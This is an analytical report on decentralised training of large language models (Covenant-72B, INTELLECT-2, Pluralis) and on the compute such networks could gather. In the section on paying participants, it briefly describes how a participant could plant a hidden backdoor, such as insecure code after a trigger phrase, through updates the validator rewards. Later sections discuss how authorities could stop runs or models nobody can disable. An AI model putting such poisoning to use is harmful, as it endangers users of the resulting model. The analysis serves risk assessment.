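The reported exchange time is close to what we would expect if the limits applied to each chip, and smaller updates or fewer participants in some rounds could explain the remaining gap. If the limits applied to each participant, the exchange would have taken more than ten times as long as reported. A limit per chip is plausible because each chip in a server stores and compresses its own eighth of the model. It also better fits an earlier run with 8 billion parameters and 15 participants, for which the team reported an exchange time of 12 seconds. With the same compression, that exchange would take about 8 seconds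 at the limits per chip and 65 seconds at the limits per participant.

Sarfi and colleagues add that the speeds came from a single test node. Downloading 38 gigabytes in 70 seconds requires a connection faster than 4 gigabits per second, which is common in data centres but rare in homes. The method would still have worked over slower connections. If communication had taken 12.5 minutes per round, the chips would have been training 62% of the time, and the run would have taken about 50% longer.

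### How to pay strangers

Unlike a company that trains on its own chips, Covenant AI couldn't assume that the training would be done as instructed. Participants were paid in tokens for their updates and could try to get paid without doing all the work, by sending random numbers, copying someone else's update, or training on less text than they should.

Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet to prevent this. A program called the validator applies a participant's update to the current model and measures how much the prediction error falls on a small batch of text. Testing everyone would take too long, so the validator tests only some of the participants each round. It keeps a running ranking, like those used for players of online games, so that one lucky or unlucky batch makes little difference.

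To catch copying, the system assigns each participant its own portion of the text. An honest participant's update should lower the model's error most on that portion. If it lowers the error more on other text, the participant gets a negative score. The validator also runs quick checks on all participants, such as whether they are working from the current version of the model.

The validator then picks the contributions for that round, and every participant downloads them and takes the same outer step. Before averaging, the software rescales the updates according to their median size so that nobody can take over the model by sending very large values. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which introduced Gauntlet, reports an earlier run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model in which the system paid participants in proportion to how useful their updates were.

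An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 of the updates went into the model. The organisers wanted a surplus so that a replacement was always ready when someone left. If the unused updates came from honest training, about 30% of the computing was wasted.

Gauntlet scores updates by prediction error, so it rewards any update that improves predictions, even one that also plants a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code after a certain phrase. Rounding updates to 2 bits and averaging them would make this attack harder, but a participant could keep contributing such updates for months. A developer that trains on its own chips doesn't have to worry about this particular attack.

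### A model from 2023

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with the models from the two earlier internet runs and with two models trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's Llama-2-70B (released in July 2023) and the LLM360 project's K2 (released in 2024). The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before any training for conversation. The compute figures use the 6ND rule, and the average covers all seven tests in the comparison.

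| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| FLOP | 0.6×10^23 | 2.9×10^23 | 4.8×10^23 | 5.5×10^23 | 8.4×10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
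| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average of seven tests | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B performs far better than the two earlier models trained over the internet, one of which, Consilience, scores no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers. Covenant-72B is level with K2 and slightly behind Llama-2-70B, which took about 1.75 times as much compute to train as Covenant-72B.

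Lidin and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models differ in their data, training recipes, number of training tokens and how they split text into tokens. For the last 14 billion tokens of Covenant-72B's training, just over 1% of the total, the team switched to better text, about a quarter of it instructions with answers. The model's MMLU score rose during this phase from 62.5, which was below both K2 and Llama-2-70B, to 67.1. Differences in data quality could therefore easily hide a moderate loss from the training method, or make one look worse than it was.

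The team then trained a chat version on its own machines rather than over the network. This version follows instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and Llama-2-70B. It also scored higher on competition mathematics, at 26% compared to K2's 19% and Llama-2-70B's 11%, but its 64% on school mathematics was well below K2's 79%.

These models were weak by the standards of 2026. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes Covenant-72B as a model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 and that "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". Judged by compute alone, it would date from even earlier. Grok 4 took a thousand times as much compute, and at fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute takes more than four years to grow that much. Even Llama 3.1-405B, which took 80 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, is now in the bottom half of Epoch AI's ranking.

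### What the same compute costs to rent

A single small company could have paid for this run. The training lasted 91 days, in 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes each. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that a server with eight B200s rented for about $50 an hour in mid-2026, or $6.25 an hour per chip.

| | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16.9 contributing participants | 295,000 B200 hours | $6.25 | $1.8 million |
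| All 24.4 active participants | 426,000 B200 hours | $6.25 | $2.7 million |
| One cluster of H100s at 40% utilisation | 337,000 H100 hours | $2.00 | $0.7 million |

The first two rows may be too low. Templar's *Checkpoint One*, a post from Covenant AI's training project, dates the launch to 12 September 2025, and TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* reported the end of pre-training only around the beginning of February. Renting all the active participants' servers for that whole period would have cost about $4 million.

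The cluster in the last row is cheaper partly because it would use its chips more efficiently. Covenant's B200s averaged about 20% of their peak speed over the run. Each round allowed a fixed 20 minutes for computation, so participants who finished early may have had to wait. A company with 256 rented H100s could have done the same number of operations in 55 days. It would also have got a slightly better model, because it could have synchronised after every step.

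The run therefore changed who paid for training but didn't make it cheaper. It took at least as many operations as ordinary training and cost more per operation. Bittensor regularly issues new tokens, called emissions, and divides them among its projects, or subnets. Covenant AI ran Subnet 3, and its participants earned that subnet's share. Renting one server for 91 days cost $109,000, so participants had to expect to sell the tokens they earned per server for at least that much. The money ultimately came from investors who bought the tokens. Margins were thin, and the team acknowledged in TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* that token prices and the cost of B200s left participants little room to optimise.

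Cruz, who works on a rival Bittensor project, argues that almost nobody can join at such prices, so the run was not permissionless in practice, even though its rules were. That criticism seems fair. Cruz adds that a single participant could in principle have trained the whole model alone, since each had a full copy, and that the others only made it faster. One server would have taken more than four years. Cruz's own system splits the model among many single chips. In a two-day test with 100 billion parameters, each copy ran on sixteen older A100s, which together cost $20 an hour. The entry price is lower, but those sixteen chips have only about a quarter of the peak speed of eight B200s, so each operation costs more.

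Model size is also limited because each participant must hold a full copy. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, or 1.2 terabytes for Covenant-72B. That is close to the most that eight B200s can hold. Each participant would need ten times as much memory to train a model ten times larger.

CrowdGPT is a volunteer project that uses people's home computers to train a shared model, *Crowd-v1*, over the internet. The model has about 657 million parameters, compared with Covenant-72B's 72 billion. The project released *Crowd-v1* untrained, with random weights, and invited volunteers to train it. At 16 bytes per parameter, training needs about 10 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

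At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, training Crowd-v1 would take about 5×10^19 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of Covenant-72B's compute. One rented H100 could do this training in a day and a half for about $75. Anyone with a decent gaming computer can take part in CrowdGPT, but a model of that size can be trained without a network.

### The split in April 2026

A month after Covenant AI published its results, it left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that the company's founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". Three people manage upgrades to the network, and Dare claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled them. He also accused Steeves of cutting off emissions to Covenant's subnets and selling tokens to put pressure on the company. The price of TAO fell 15% within two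 hours.

Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running, and that this changed their emissions just as anyone's sale would. He did not answer the claim that he controlled the network's upgrades.

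Steeves then took over Subnet 3 under the name Teutonic and promised a trillion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) put the planned duration at about four weeks. Training the model in that time, with all parameters active and as many tokens as Covenant-72B, would have taken about 750 servers of the kind Covenant's participants used, instead of 17. Each participant would also have needed more than a hundred B200s to hold a copy of the model.

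The plan shrank quickly. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that Teutonic started on 13 April with a model of 0.9 billion parameters, and TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reports that by about June Steeves was working on one with 24 billion. The model released in August, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, has 8.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the number promised.

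Teutonic also gave up joint training. Each participant takes the current best model, improves it alone by any method, and submits the result. If the new model predicts a sample of text clearly better, it replaces the old one, and the new model's owner collects all the subnet's emissions until another model beats it. Between June and August there were 2,163 contests and 203 changes of leader. Participants exchange whole models only every few hours or days, so there is little communication to reduce.

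Dendrite Holdings reports that the resulting model beats Covenant-72B with an eighth of the parameters, averaging 62.3 against 57.6 on eleven tests and scoring 75.3 against 67.1 on MMLU. But nobody has reproduced the scores, and the model card doesn't identify the training data or rule out that it contained test questions. The card also includes a warning that it documents no safety training.

Covenant AI said it would continue elsewhere, and its researchers were still revising the SparseLoCo paper in July. Neither side has released a larger jointly trained model than Covenant-72B.

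### Who could stop such a run

No single owner could have switched off all the chips that trained Covenant-72B, but the run depended on a few services and people, and anyone wanting to stop it could have started with those.

- **The storage service.** Participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's R2, a commercial service run by an American company, which could have closed their accounts.
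- **The validator.** It chose the contributions for each round. Without it, participants would not have known which updates to apply.
- **The organisers.** Covenant AI's staff chose the text and adjusted the training as it went along. When progress stalled late in the run, they lowered the size of the outer step from 1 to 0.65.
- **The payments.** Participants were spending about $1,200 a day per server, and few would have continued for long without tokens.

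By either account of the April dispute, the network had no reliable way to keep paying for a training run that a powerful insider had turned against. Dare's account implies that one man could cut off a subnet's income, while Steeves's implies that any large holder could reduce it by selling. In that case, a determined opponent with enough money could also reduce it.

Some of these parts would be easy to replace. Crucible Labs' *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024) noted concerns about Subnet 3's reliance on R2 long before the run, and described another subnet whose participants exchanged data directly. Psyche also connects its participants directly. Direct exchange would have been slower for Covenant-72B, because each participant would have had to send about 38 gigabytes per round. With R2, each participant uploaded its 2 gigabytes once and Cloudflare delivered the copies.

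Restarting the run would have been easier than starting from nothing, because every participant had the complete current weights and Covenant AI published intermediate versions for anyone to download. A group that lost its validator or storage could have continued from the last version under another name, perhaps on another blockchain. Small runs already take very little organising. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes how Steeves started training a 3-billion-parameter model on 128 strangers' machines in five minutes, for tokens worth roughly $1,500 at April's prices. Finding 17 servers with eight B200s each is harder, and their owners would need a new reason to take part.

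An authority would at least have known about the run. Satellites can't detect twenty servers in different buildings, but an open network has to advertise to attract strangers. Covenant AI announced its run publicly and recorded participation on a public blockchain. The authority would have had three months or more to act. It could probably have halted training within days by ordering Cloudflare and Covenant AI to stop, if it had jurisdiction over both. To keep the run from resuming elsewhere, it would have had to find the servers' owners, whom the blockchain identifies only by number, or trace the chips through the companies that sold or rented them. It could not have recalled versions of the model that people had already downloaded.

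## INTELLECT-2 and Node0: sharing out reinforcement learning and the model itself

Two other designs require less of participants than Covenant-72B, where each had to train a full copy of the model. For INTELLECT-2, the start-up Prime Intellect had outsiders generate practice answers for reinforcement learning and updated the model on its own cluster. For Node0, the start-up Pluralis Research divided the layers of one model among the participants, so each held only a small part. Splitting the model also makes it unclear who, if anyone, has the finished model.

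### How INTELLECT-2 divided the work

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. One round went like this:

1. The training cluster sent its latest weights to relay servers, and every worker downloaded them.
2. The workers attempted 256 problems, 16 times each.
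3. A program scored each attempt 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
4. Validators checked that the workers had used the right model and problems.
5. The cluster trained on the accepted attempts and produced new weights.

The training step compares attempts at the same problem. In its simplest form, and leaving aside a smaller penalty for answers of the wrong length, the rule is

**advantage = score − average score of the group**

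If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

Workers send back little data, because each attempt is only text. If attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, all 4,096 in a round would come to about 160 megabytes. Workers also exchange nothing with one another, whereas replicas using DiLoCo must combine their changes to the whole model. The only large transfer is the download of the weights, which came to 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach the workers, at about 590 megabits per second. This download was larger than the one Covenant-72B's participants made each round, but no worker had to stop and wait for it.

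### Why outdated attempts still work

After the 14-minute broadcast, the workers and validators needed another 22 to 29 minutes to produce enough checked attempts. The cluster took only 21 or 22 minutes per round of training, so it had already updated the model by the time a batch was ready. It therefore trained on attempts from a version of the model about two rounds old. This method, called asynchronous reinforcement learning, kept the cluster busy as well as the workers and validators.

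An attempt written by an older version of the model is still useful because its score doesn't depend on which version wrote it. The weights also change only slightly in each round, so the old version makes much the same mistakes as the new one. Before training on an attempt, the cluster recalculates how likely the current model would be to write each token, and uses those probabilities to adjust the weights. Jaghouar and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its scores rose as fast with attempts up to four rounds old as with fresh ones. The test was small, and longer delays might do more harm.

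Asynchronous training also makes it fairly easy to check strangers' work. While generating an attempt, each worker records a fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A validator runs the finished text through the same model and compares the fingerprints, which reveals whether the worker used a smaller or altered model. Running the text through the model is up to 100 times faster than generating it. Covenant AI had to estimate how useful each update was, but here the validator can compare the work with what the computation should have produced. Planting a hidden behaviour is also harder, because a worker can submit only text that the assigned model could plausibly have written.

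### Why generating took more compute than training

Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so a developer that trained on every attempt would use three times as much compute for training as for generation. In INTELLECT-2, the workers that generated attempts instead used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as the cluster that trained on them.

One reason is that many attempts were useless for training. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. The cluster discarded such groups and waited for more until it had a full batch. The other reason, as Epoch AI explains, is that generation uses chips inefficiently. The model generates one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each, whereas in training it processes a whole text at once. Discarded attempts alone would explain a ratio of 4.5 only if the cluster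 discarded more than 90% of tokens, so the ratio probably also reflects idle chip capacity.

Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of compute to grow as developers train on harder problems, because fewer attempts will succeed. That would suit decentralised training, since generating needs about an eighth of the memory that training does. It would also matter for laws based mainly on training compute. Prime Intellect's own cluster supplied only about a fifth of the compute for INTELLECT-2, so counting that cluster alone would miss most of the run.

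### What INTELLECT-2 gained

The system worked, but the model barely improved on the one it started from.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 | +0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 | +1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 | +0.5 |
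| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 | −1.9 |

The AIME has 30 problems a year, so even the largest gain is less than one problem. The model also didn't learn to keep to a requested length, which was the run's other aim. Jaghouar and colleagues blame the starting model, QwQ-32B, which had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. That is plausible, since the model's scores on its training problems did rise. But the run lasted only two weeks, and it doesn't show whether a decentralised network can produce a large improvement.

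Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in one cluster. It used asynchronous reinforcement learning again, on a larger scale, and Epoch AI thinks this prepares the way for larger decentralised runs. The use of the method within a single cluster also suggests that it can help developers who don't need outside workers.

### Splitting one model between many machines

INTELLECT-2's workers each had to hold all 62 gigabytes of weights, which is more than one consumer graphics card can hold. Pluralis avoids storing the whole model on each machine by using pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers into consecutive stages and puts each stage on a different machine. The first machine processes a piece of text through its layers and passes the results, called activations, to the next machine, which continues the calculation. The last machine predicts the next tokens and measures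 the error. The calculation then runs backwards through the stages, and each machine works out how to adjust its own layers. The pipeline processes many pieces of text at once, which keeps every stage in use.

Meta divided Llama 3.1-405B's layers in the same way, but inside one building. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) explains that a pipeline needs much less communication than splitting individual layers between machines, because data passes only from one stage to the next.

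Sending activations between machines is slow over a home connection. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a model with 7.5 billion parameters that represents each token by about 4,000 numbers. The activations for one text of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes and take five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If each of the model's 32 layers were on a separate machine, a single forward pass would take about three minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of passes.

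### Why wider models are easier to split

The number of values that represent each token is the model's width, d. A stage sends d numbers per token to the next stage, so doubling the width doubles the traffic. But a layer's weights form grids whose sides both grow with the width, and a typical layer has about 12d² of them. Each weight takes part in two operations per token, so for a stage with L layers

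**operations per number sent ≈ 2 × 12 × L × d² ÷ d = 24 × L × d**

With four layers per stage and a width of 5,120, a machine does about 490,000 operations for every number it sends. At twice the width, it does about 980,000. Because the machine then sends less data for the same amount of computing, it can use a slower connection. In data parallelism, by contrast, the updates grow as fast as the model does.

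Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe Pluralis's latest system in *Agora* and argue that larger models will therefore be easier to train this way. The advantage is limited because a consumer card can hold only a few layers of a very large model, so a developer has to add stages, and each stage adds another trip across the internet.

### Sending 51 numbers instead of 5,120

In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, and each stage passes this total to the next. Pluralis reduces this traffic further by building the model so that every layer can change the total only along a small set of shared directions, called a subspace.

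A point in a room normally takes three coordinates to describe. If everyone knows that it lies on a particular tabletop, two are enough. In the same way, a stage can describe a total of 5,120 numbers with about 51 coordinates. If X is the total, F is the part the receiver already knows from the token and its position, and U is the grid of numbers that defines the shared directions, then

**sent: Z = (X − F) × U**

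**rebuilt: X = Z × Uᵀ + F**

where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. The traffic falls 100-fold in both directions, and the receiver recovers X exactly, apart from rounding. In Snewin's example, the five seconds become 0.05.

The restriction leaves the model with fewer trainable parameters. Pluralis's latest model has 8.6 billion, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) found in *Subspace Networks* that training with this method over connections as slow as 80 megabits per second matched ordinary training over 100-gigabit-per-second links. They work at Pluralis, but Snewin reports that others have reproduced the method with a billion-parameter model.

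Other groups are trying to avoid full copies of the model. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, gave each block of layers its own training goal so that workers could train blocks separately. Their small test model had a prediction error of 1.36, close to the figure of about 1.32 for an ordinary model.

### From Node0 to Pluralis-8B

Pluralis first used its method to train an 8-billion-parameter model similar in design to Llama. It then opened training to the public with Node0, in which more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Participants joined and left so often that some machines averaged their changes with only a tenth of the others holding the same stage.

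Pluralis-8B, the successor to Node0, ran for 40 days in May and June 2026. Avraham and colleagues trained it on 500 billion tokens using 3.1×10^22 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the compute for Covenant-72B. 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at any time. Each participant needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, the amount on a high-end gaming card. Training the whole model on one machine would take about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bytes per parameter.

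Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without disrupting training for long. Programs called trainers passed each piece of text from stage to stage, choosing faster machines more often and skipping any that had failed. Every 20 steps, machines holding the same stage averaged 5% of their weights in the background.

For each unit of peak chip speed, the network processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster training a similar model, so it would need about 1.6 times as much chip capacity to finish in the same time. The model's prediction error ended at 2.41. It stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a data centre, though the reference run covered only a little under half the training. The reference model had the same restricted design, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not the effect of the restriction. Avraham and colleagues judged the run by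 its training error rather than test scores, so it is hard to say how capable the model is.

The run also depended heavily on Pluralis. Outsiders could contribute only to the five middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last, which had 30% of the network's peak computing speed. Pluralis also kept four machines in each middle stage. If those were the same type as its machines in the first stage, it supplied more than half of the network's peak speed. A central service controlled who could join. It received requests from 612 internet addresses, admitted 208, and rejected the rest, mostly because the run was full.

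### Who has the model

Everyone who worked on INTELLECT-2 had the complete weights, as Covenant-72B's participants did. Prime Intellect also published the final INTELLECT-2 model. Once that many people have a model, no one can sell exclusive access to it or take it back.

Avraham and colleagues write that in their design "no single party ever possesses the full weights". That is true of the outside participants in Pluralis-8B, who never received the first or last stage, but not, in practice, of Pluralis itself. The company had machines in every stage and saved copies of each stage to its own cloud storage, so it could have assembled the model at any time.

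Pluralis wants future models to be split among participants so that no one holds a full copy. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that few people will help pay for a frontier model without a return. They say that if no participant can copy the model, the network can charge for its use and share the income among those who trained it.

Splitting the model isn't enough to prevent copying. A participant could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every stage. Long and colleagues' answer is to keep changing the stages so that pieces from different times don't fit together. If V is the last set of weights in one stage and U the first set in the next, the network picks a random matrix M, multiplies V by M, and multiplies U by the inverse of M:

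**(V × M) × (M⁻¹ × U) = V × U**

The two changes cancel out, so the model behaves as before. As a simplified example, suppose one stage doubles its output and the next halves it, and that after a later change the first multiplies by six and the second divides by six. A thief who combined the early version of the first stage with the later version of the second would get a third of the right value. When the multipliers are random matrices with thousands of rows instead of single numbers, the thief has no easy way to find the correction.

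The protection depends on nobody controlling many of the machines. Long and colleagues estimate an attacker's chance of collecting a matching set as

**chance ≈ (T − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S**

where p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage, S is the number of stages and T is the number of periods between changes. The formula holds only while the chance is small. With 20 stages, ten copies of each and a million periods, an attacker with 0.1% of the machines has essentially no chance. For an attacker with 10%, their exact formula gives a 42% chance within any three consecutive periods, so success is almost certain. The scheme would not have kept Pluralis-8B from Pluralis, which had machines in every stage at once.

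### How well Pluralis has tested the idea

Long and colleagues ran all their tests on single machines that simulated a network. They applied 10,000 changes to two models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, and the output stayed almost the same. In tests with small models, the changes increased training time by 1.6%. They also simulated an attack by joining mismatched layers of the billion-parameter model and retraining the result. Restoring its performance took at least 60% of the compute needed to train the model from scratch.

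An attacker who had every stage could therefore still save up to 40% of the cost, which might tempt a large company or a state. Long and colleagues did not test attacks that exploit timing or other leaks from real machines. They describe how an attacker could calculate the missing correction after seeing the same text pass through at two different times, but they consider this impractical and easy to prevent. Secrecy would not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. The scheme looks promising for deterring casual copying, but nobody should yet rely on it to contain a dangerous model.

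### What a model without a holder would mean

In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Pluralis's founder, Long (2024), set out to build an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" rival to the large companies' models. An unextractable model would be open in a narrower sense than Covenant-72B. Anyone could read its code and perhaps help to train it, but people could use it only through the network and on the network's terms. Outside researchers could not download it to study how it works, but nobody could download it to remove its safety training either, which anyone can do with an open-weight model.

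Contributors would own a claim on the income, not the model. Somebody would still have to set prices, decide which requests to refuse and choose when to retrain. Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor's co-founder suggests that a few insiders could end up making these decisions even in a nominally decentralised network.

Accountability is the most serious problem. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use. This is a weak safeguard, because restricting the model's use would reduce the income those participants earn from it.

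In principle, such a model could still be stopped by removing all the copies of one stage, because every token has to pass through every stage. An older backup of that stage would no longer fit the others, and a backup of all the stages from the same moment would be the complete copy that the scheme is meant to prevent. But an authority would first have to find every machine with that stage, and the network would hide which machines those were. For now, the authority could instead go to Pluralis, which decides who may join and can cut off any machine by refusing to renew its credentials.

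## Folding@home and Bitcoin: how much compute a network could gather

The networks behind Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-2 and Pluralis-8B were all small. Matching the largest frontier run would take about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B used, and someone would have to persuade the owners of enough chips to join. Epoch AI studied this problem in December 2025 and concluded that decentralised training at frontier scale is technically feasible, but that networks are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. Events since then mostly support that conclusion, though some frontier models need less compute than many people had assumed.

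### Growing 20-fold a year

Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. The frontier was then about 1,000 times ahead. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year:

**years to catch up = log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5**

Epoch AI itself estimates five and a half years, which would fit a starting gap of about 2,000. Either way, decentralised runs would catch up around the end of 2030 or in 2031.

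The trend is a poor guide to the future because it started from very small runs. Dividing the compute of Consilience, one of the largest decentralised runs of 2025, by 600,000 gives a starting point of about 5×10^17 FLOP, which one H100 can do in 20 minutes. Projects that small can grow 20-fold by borrowing a few more machines. Renting the hardware for Covenant-72B, by contrast, would have cost $1.8 million to $2.7 million. At the same price per operation, a run 20 times larger would cost $36 million to $54 million, and two more 20-fold increases would raise the cost to $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion and then to $14 billion to $22 billion. Chips are getting cheaper, but not nearly fast enough to offset this.

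The two trends would also meet at an implausible size, about 1.6×10^30 FLOP after five years of growth. A training run that large would cost over $2 trillion at the prices and utilisation used for Llama 3.1-405B. Frontier developers may not reach that size either, and if their growth slows, the networks will have a smaller gap to close.

### Whether the connections would cope

Epoch AI does not expect slow connections to be the main obstacle. Its starting point is INTELLECT-1, which took 6×10^22 FLOP and reduced traffic in only two ways, by exchanging updates every 100 steps and rounding them to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of the values would cut traffic eightfold, so the same connections could support a model eight times larger. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so compute grows with the square of model size, in this case by a factor of 64. Training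 during exchanges to avoid most of the wait, as Streaming DiLoCo does, would allow another doubling in size and four times the compute.

Together these steps give 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or 1.5×10^25 FLOP. That is only 3% of Grok 4's training compute, but participants with faster connections could reach a higher total. Nobody has tested all these techniques together at this scale, and Epoch AI expects some of them to fail.

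Memory could be a tighter limit than traffic. A model 16 times the size of INTELLECT-1 would have 160 billion parameters, and training it would take about 2.6 terabytes of memory, more than a server with eight B200s has. So each participant would need several servers, or the network would have to split the model among participants, as Pluralis does.

### Two million volunteers

Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing project so far. Since 2000, people have let it use their computers to simulate how proteins move and fold, which helps researchers study diseases. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic it reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a company building a decentralised training network, puts the number of devices at 2 million.

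Epoch AI calculated what a network of that speed could do in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

**2.43×10^18 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP**

Folding@home's peak computing rate equals that of about 6,100 H100s at 40% utilisation, which would cost $30 million to rent for 100 days. In that time they would perform about as much computation as GPT-4's training required. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs of that size a month, or one in little more than a day.

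Even 2×10^25 is generous, because protein simulation suits volunteers' computers far better than training. Folding@home can give each computer a separate piece of work and wait for the result. If a volunteer switches off, someone else can redo that piece. Training has to combine the work of all the computers repeatedly, and the devices need enough memory for the model. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of this size suits a model with about 420 billion parameters. Training it would take 6.7 terabytes of memory, as much as 280 high-end gaming cards have, and most volunteers have less powerful machines.

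If all 2 million devices had such cards, they could hold about 7,000 copies of the model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training replicas across 10,000 nodes reduces efficiency sixfold. A loss of that size would leave the volunteers with the equivalent of 3.5×10^24 FLOP, about what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. A single cluster could do that much computation for around $5 million.

The volunteers would pay more than that for electricity. If we guess that each device drew an extra 100 watts, 100 days of power would cost about $70 million at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Today's graphics cards do far more work per watt than those of 2020, so a new network would need less electricity for the same work. Still, Gensyn points out that volunteers bear all their own costs, which limits how large such projects can grow. Folding@home's volunteers also had an unusually good reason to help at its peak,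 when many of them were stuck at home in a pandemic that its research might help to end.

### Bitcoin's $30 billion

Payment can attract far more hardware than goodwill. Bitcoin's miners run machines that guess numbers until one of them meets a rule set by the network, and the winner earns new coins. Epoch AI estimated what all this equipment is worth from the figures of one mining company, IREN, which reported a cost of $30 million for each exahash per second (a billion billion guesses a second), including buildings and power equipment. The whole network made about 943 exahashes per second:

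**943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion**

Epoch AI rounds this to $30 billion and says it would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre. At Epoch AI's later estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would buy about 0.8 gigawatts. A gigawatt site could complete a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP in a little under four months, which is six times the compute of Grok 4, a model from July 2025. Spread over 10,000 nodes with a sixfold penalty, the same equipment would do the equivalent of 5×10^26 FLOP, the same as Grok 4.

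Gensyn compares electricity use and gets a much more hopeful answer. It estimates that Bitcoin consumes about 150 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 17 gigawatts, and expects networks like this to stay several times larger than AI data centres. But electricity use is a misleading measure. On IREN's figures, mining equipment costs $2 million per megawatt, whereas an AI data centre costs about $38 million per megawatt. At those prices, all of Bitcoin's equipment would cost about $34 billion, less than a single one-gigawatt AI data centre, even though Bitcoin uses 17 times as much power.

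Bitcoin mining equipment can't train models, because its chips are built only for the guessing that mining requires. The $30 billion is therefore evidence of how much people will invest in a decentralised network, but not of how much hardware is available for training. Gensyn concedes that computing power for mining and for training is not interchangeable. Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer match, since its miners used several million graphics cards until it abandoned mining in 2022. Those cards could do some training, but a typical one has only a fraction of an H100's memory.

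### Idle chips

Most of the world's AI chips already have the right design and enough memory. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and thought that a significant fraction might sit idle for long periods. A run the size of Grok 4's would seem to need very few of them:

| | Compute needed | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Share of the 2025 stock |
|---|---|---|---|
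| One cluster at 40% utilisation | 5×10^26 FLOP | 146,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 nodes at 20% utilisation, as for Covenant-72B | 3×10^27 FLOP | 1.8 million | 11% |

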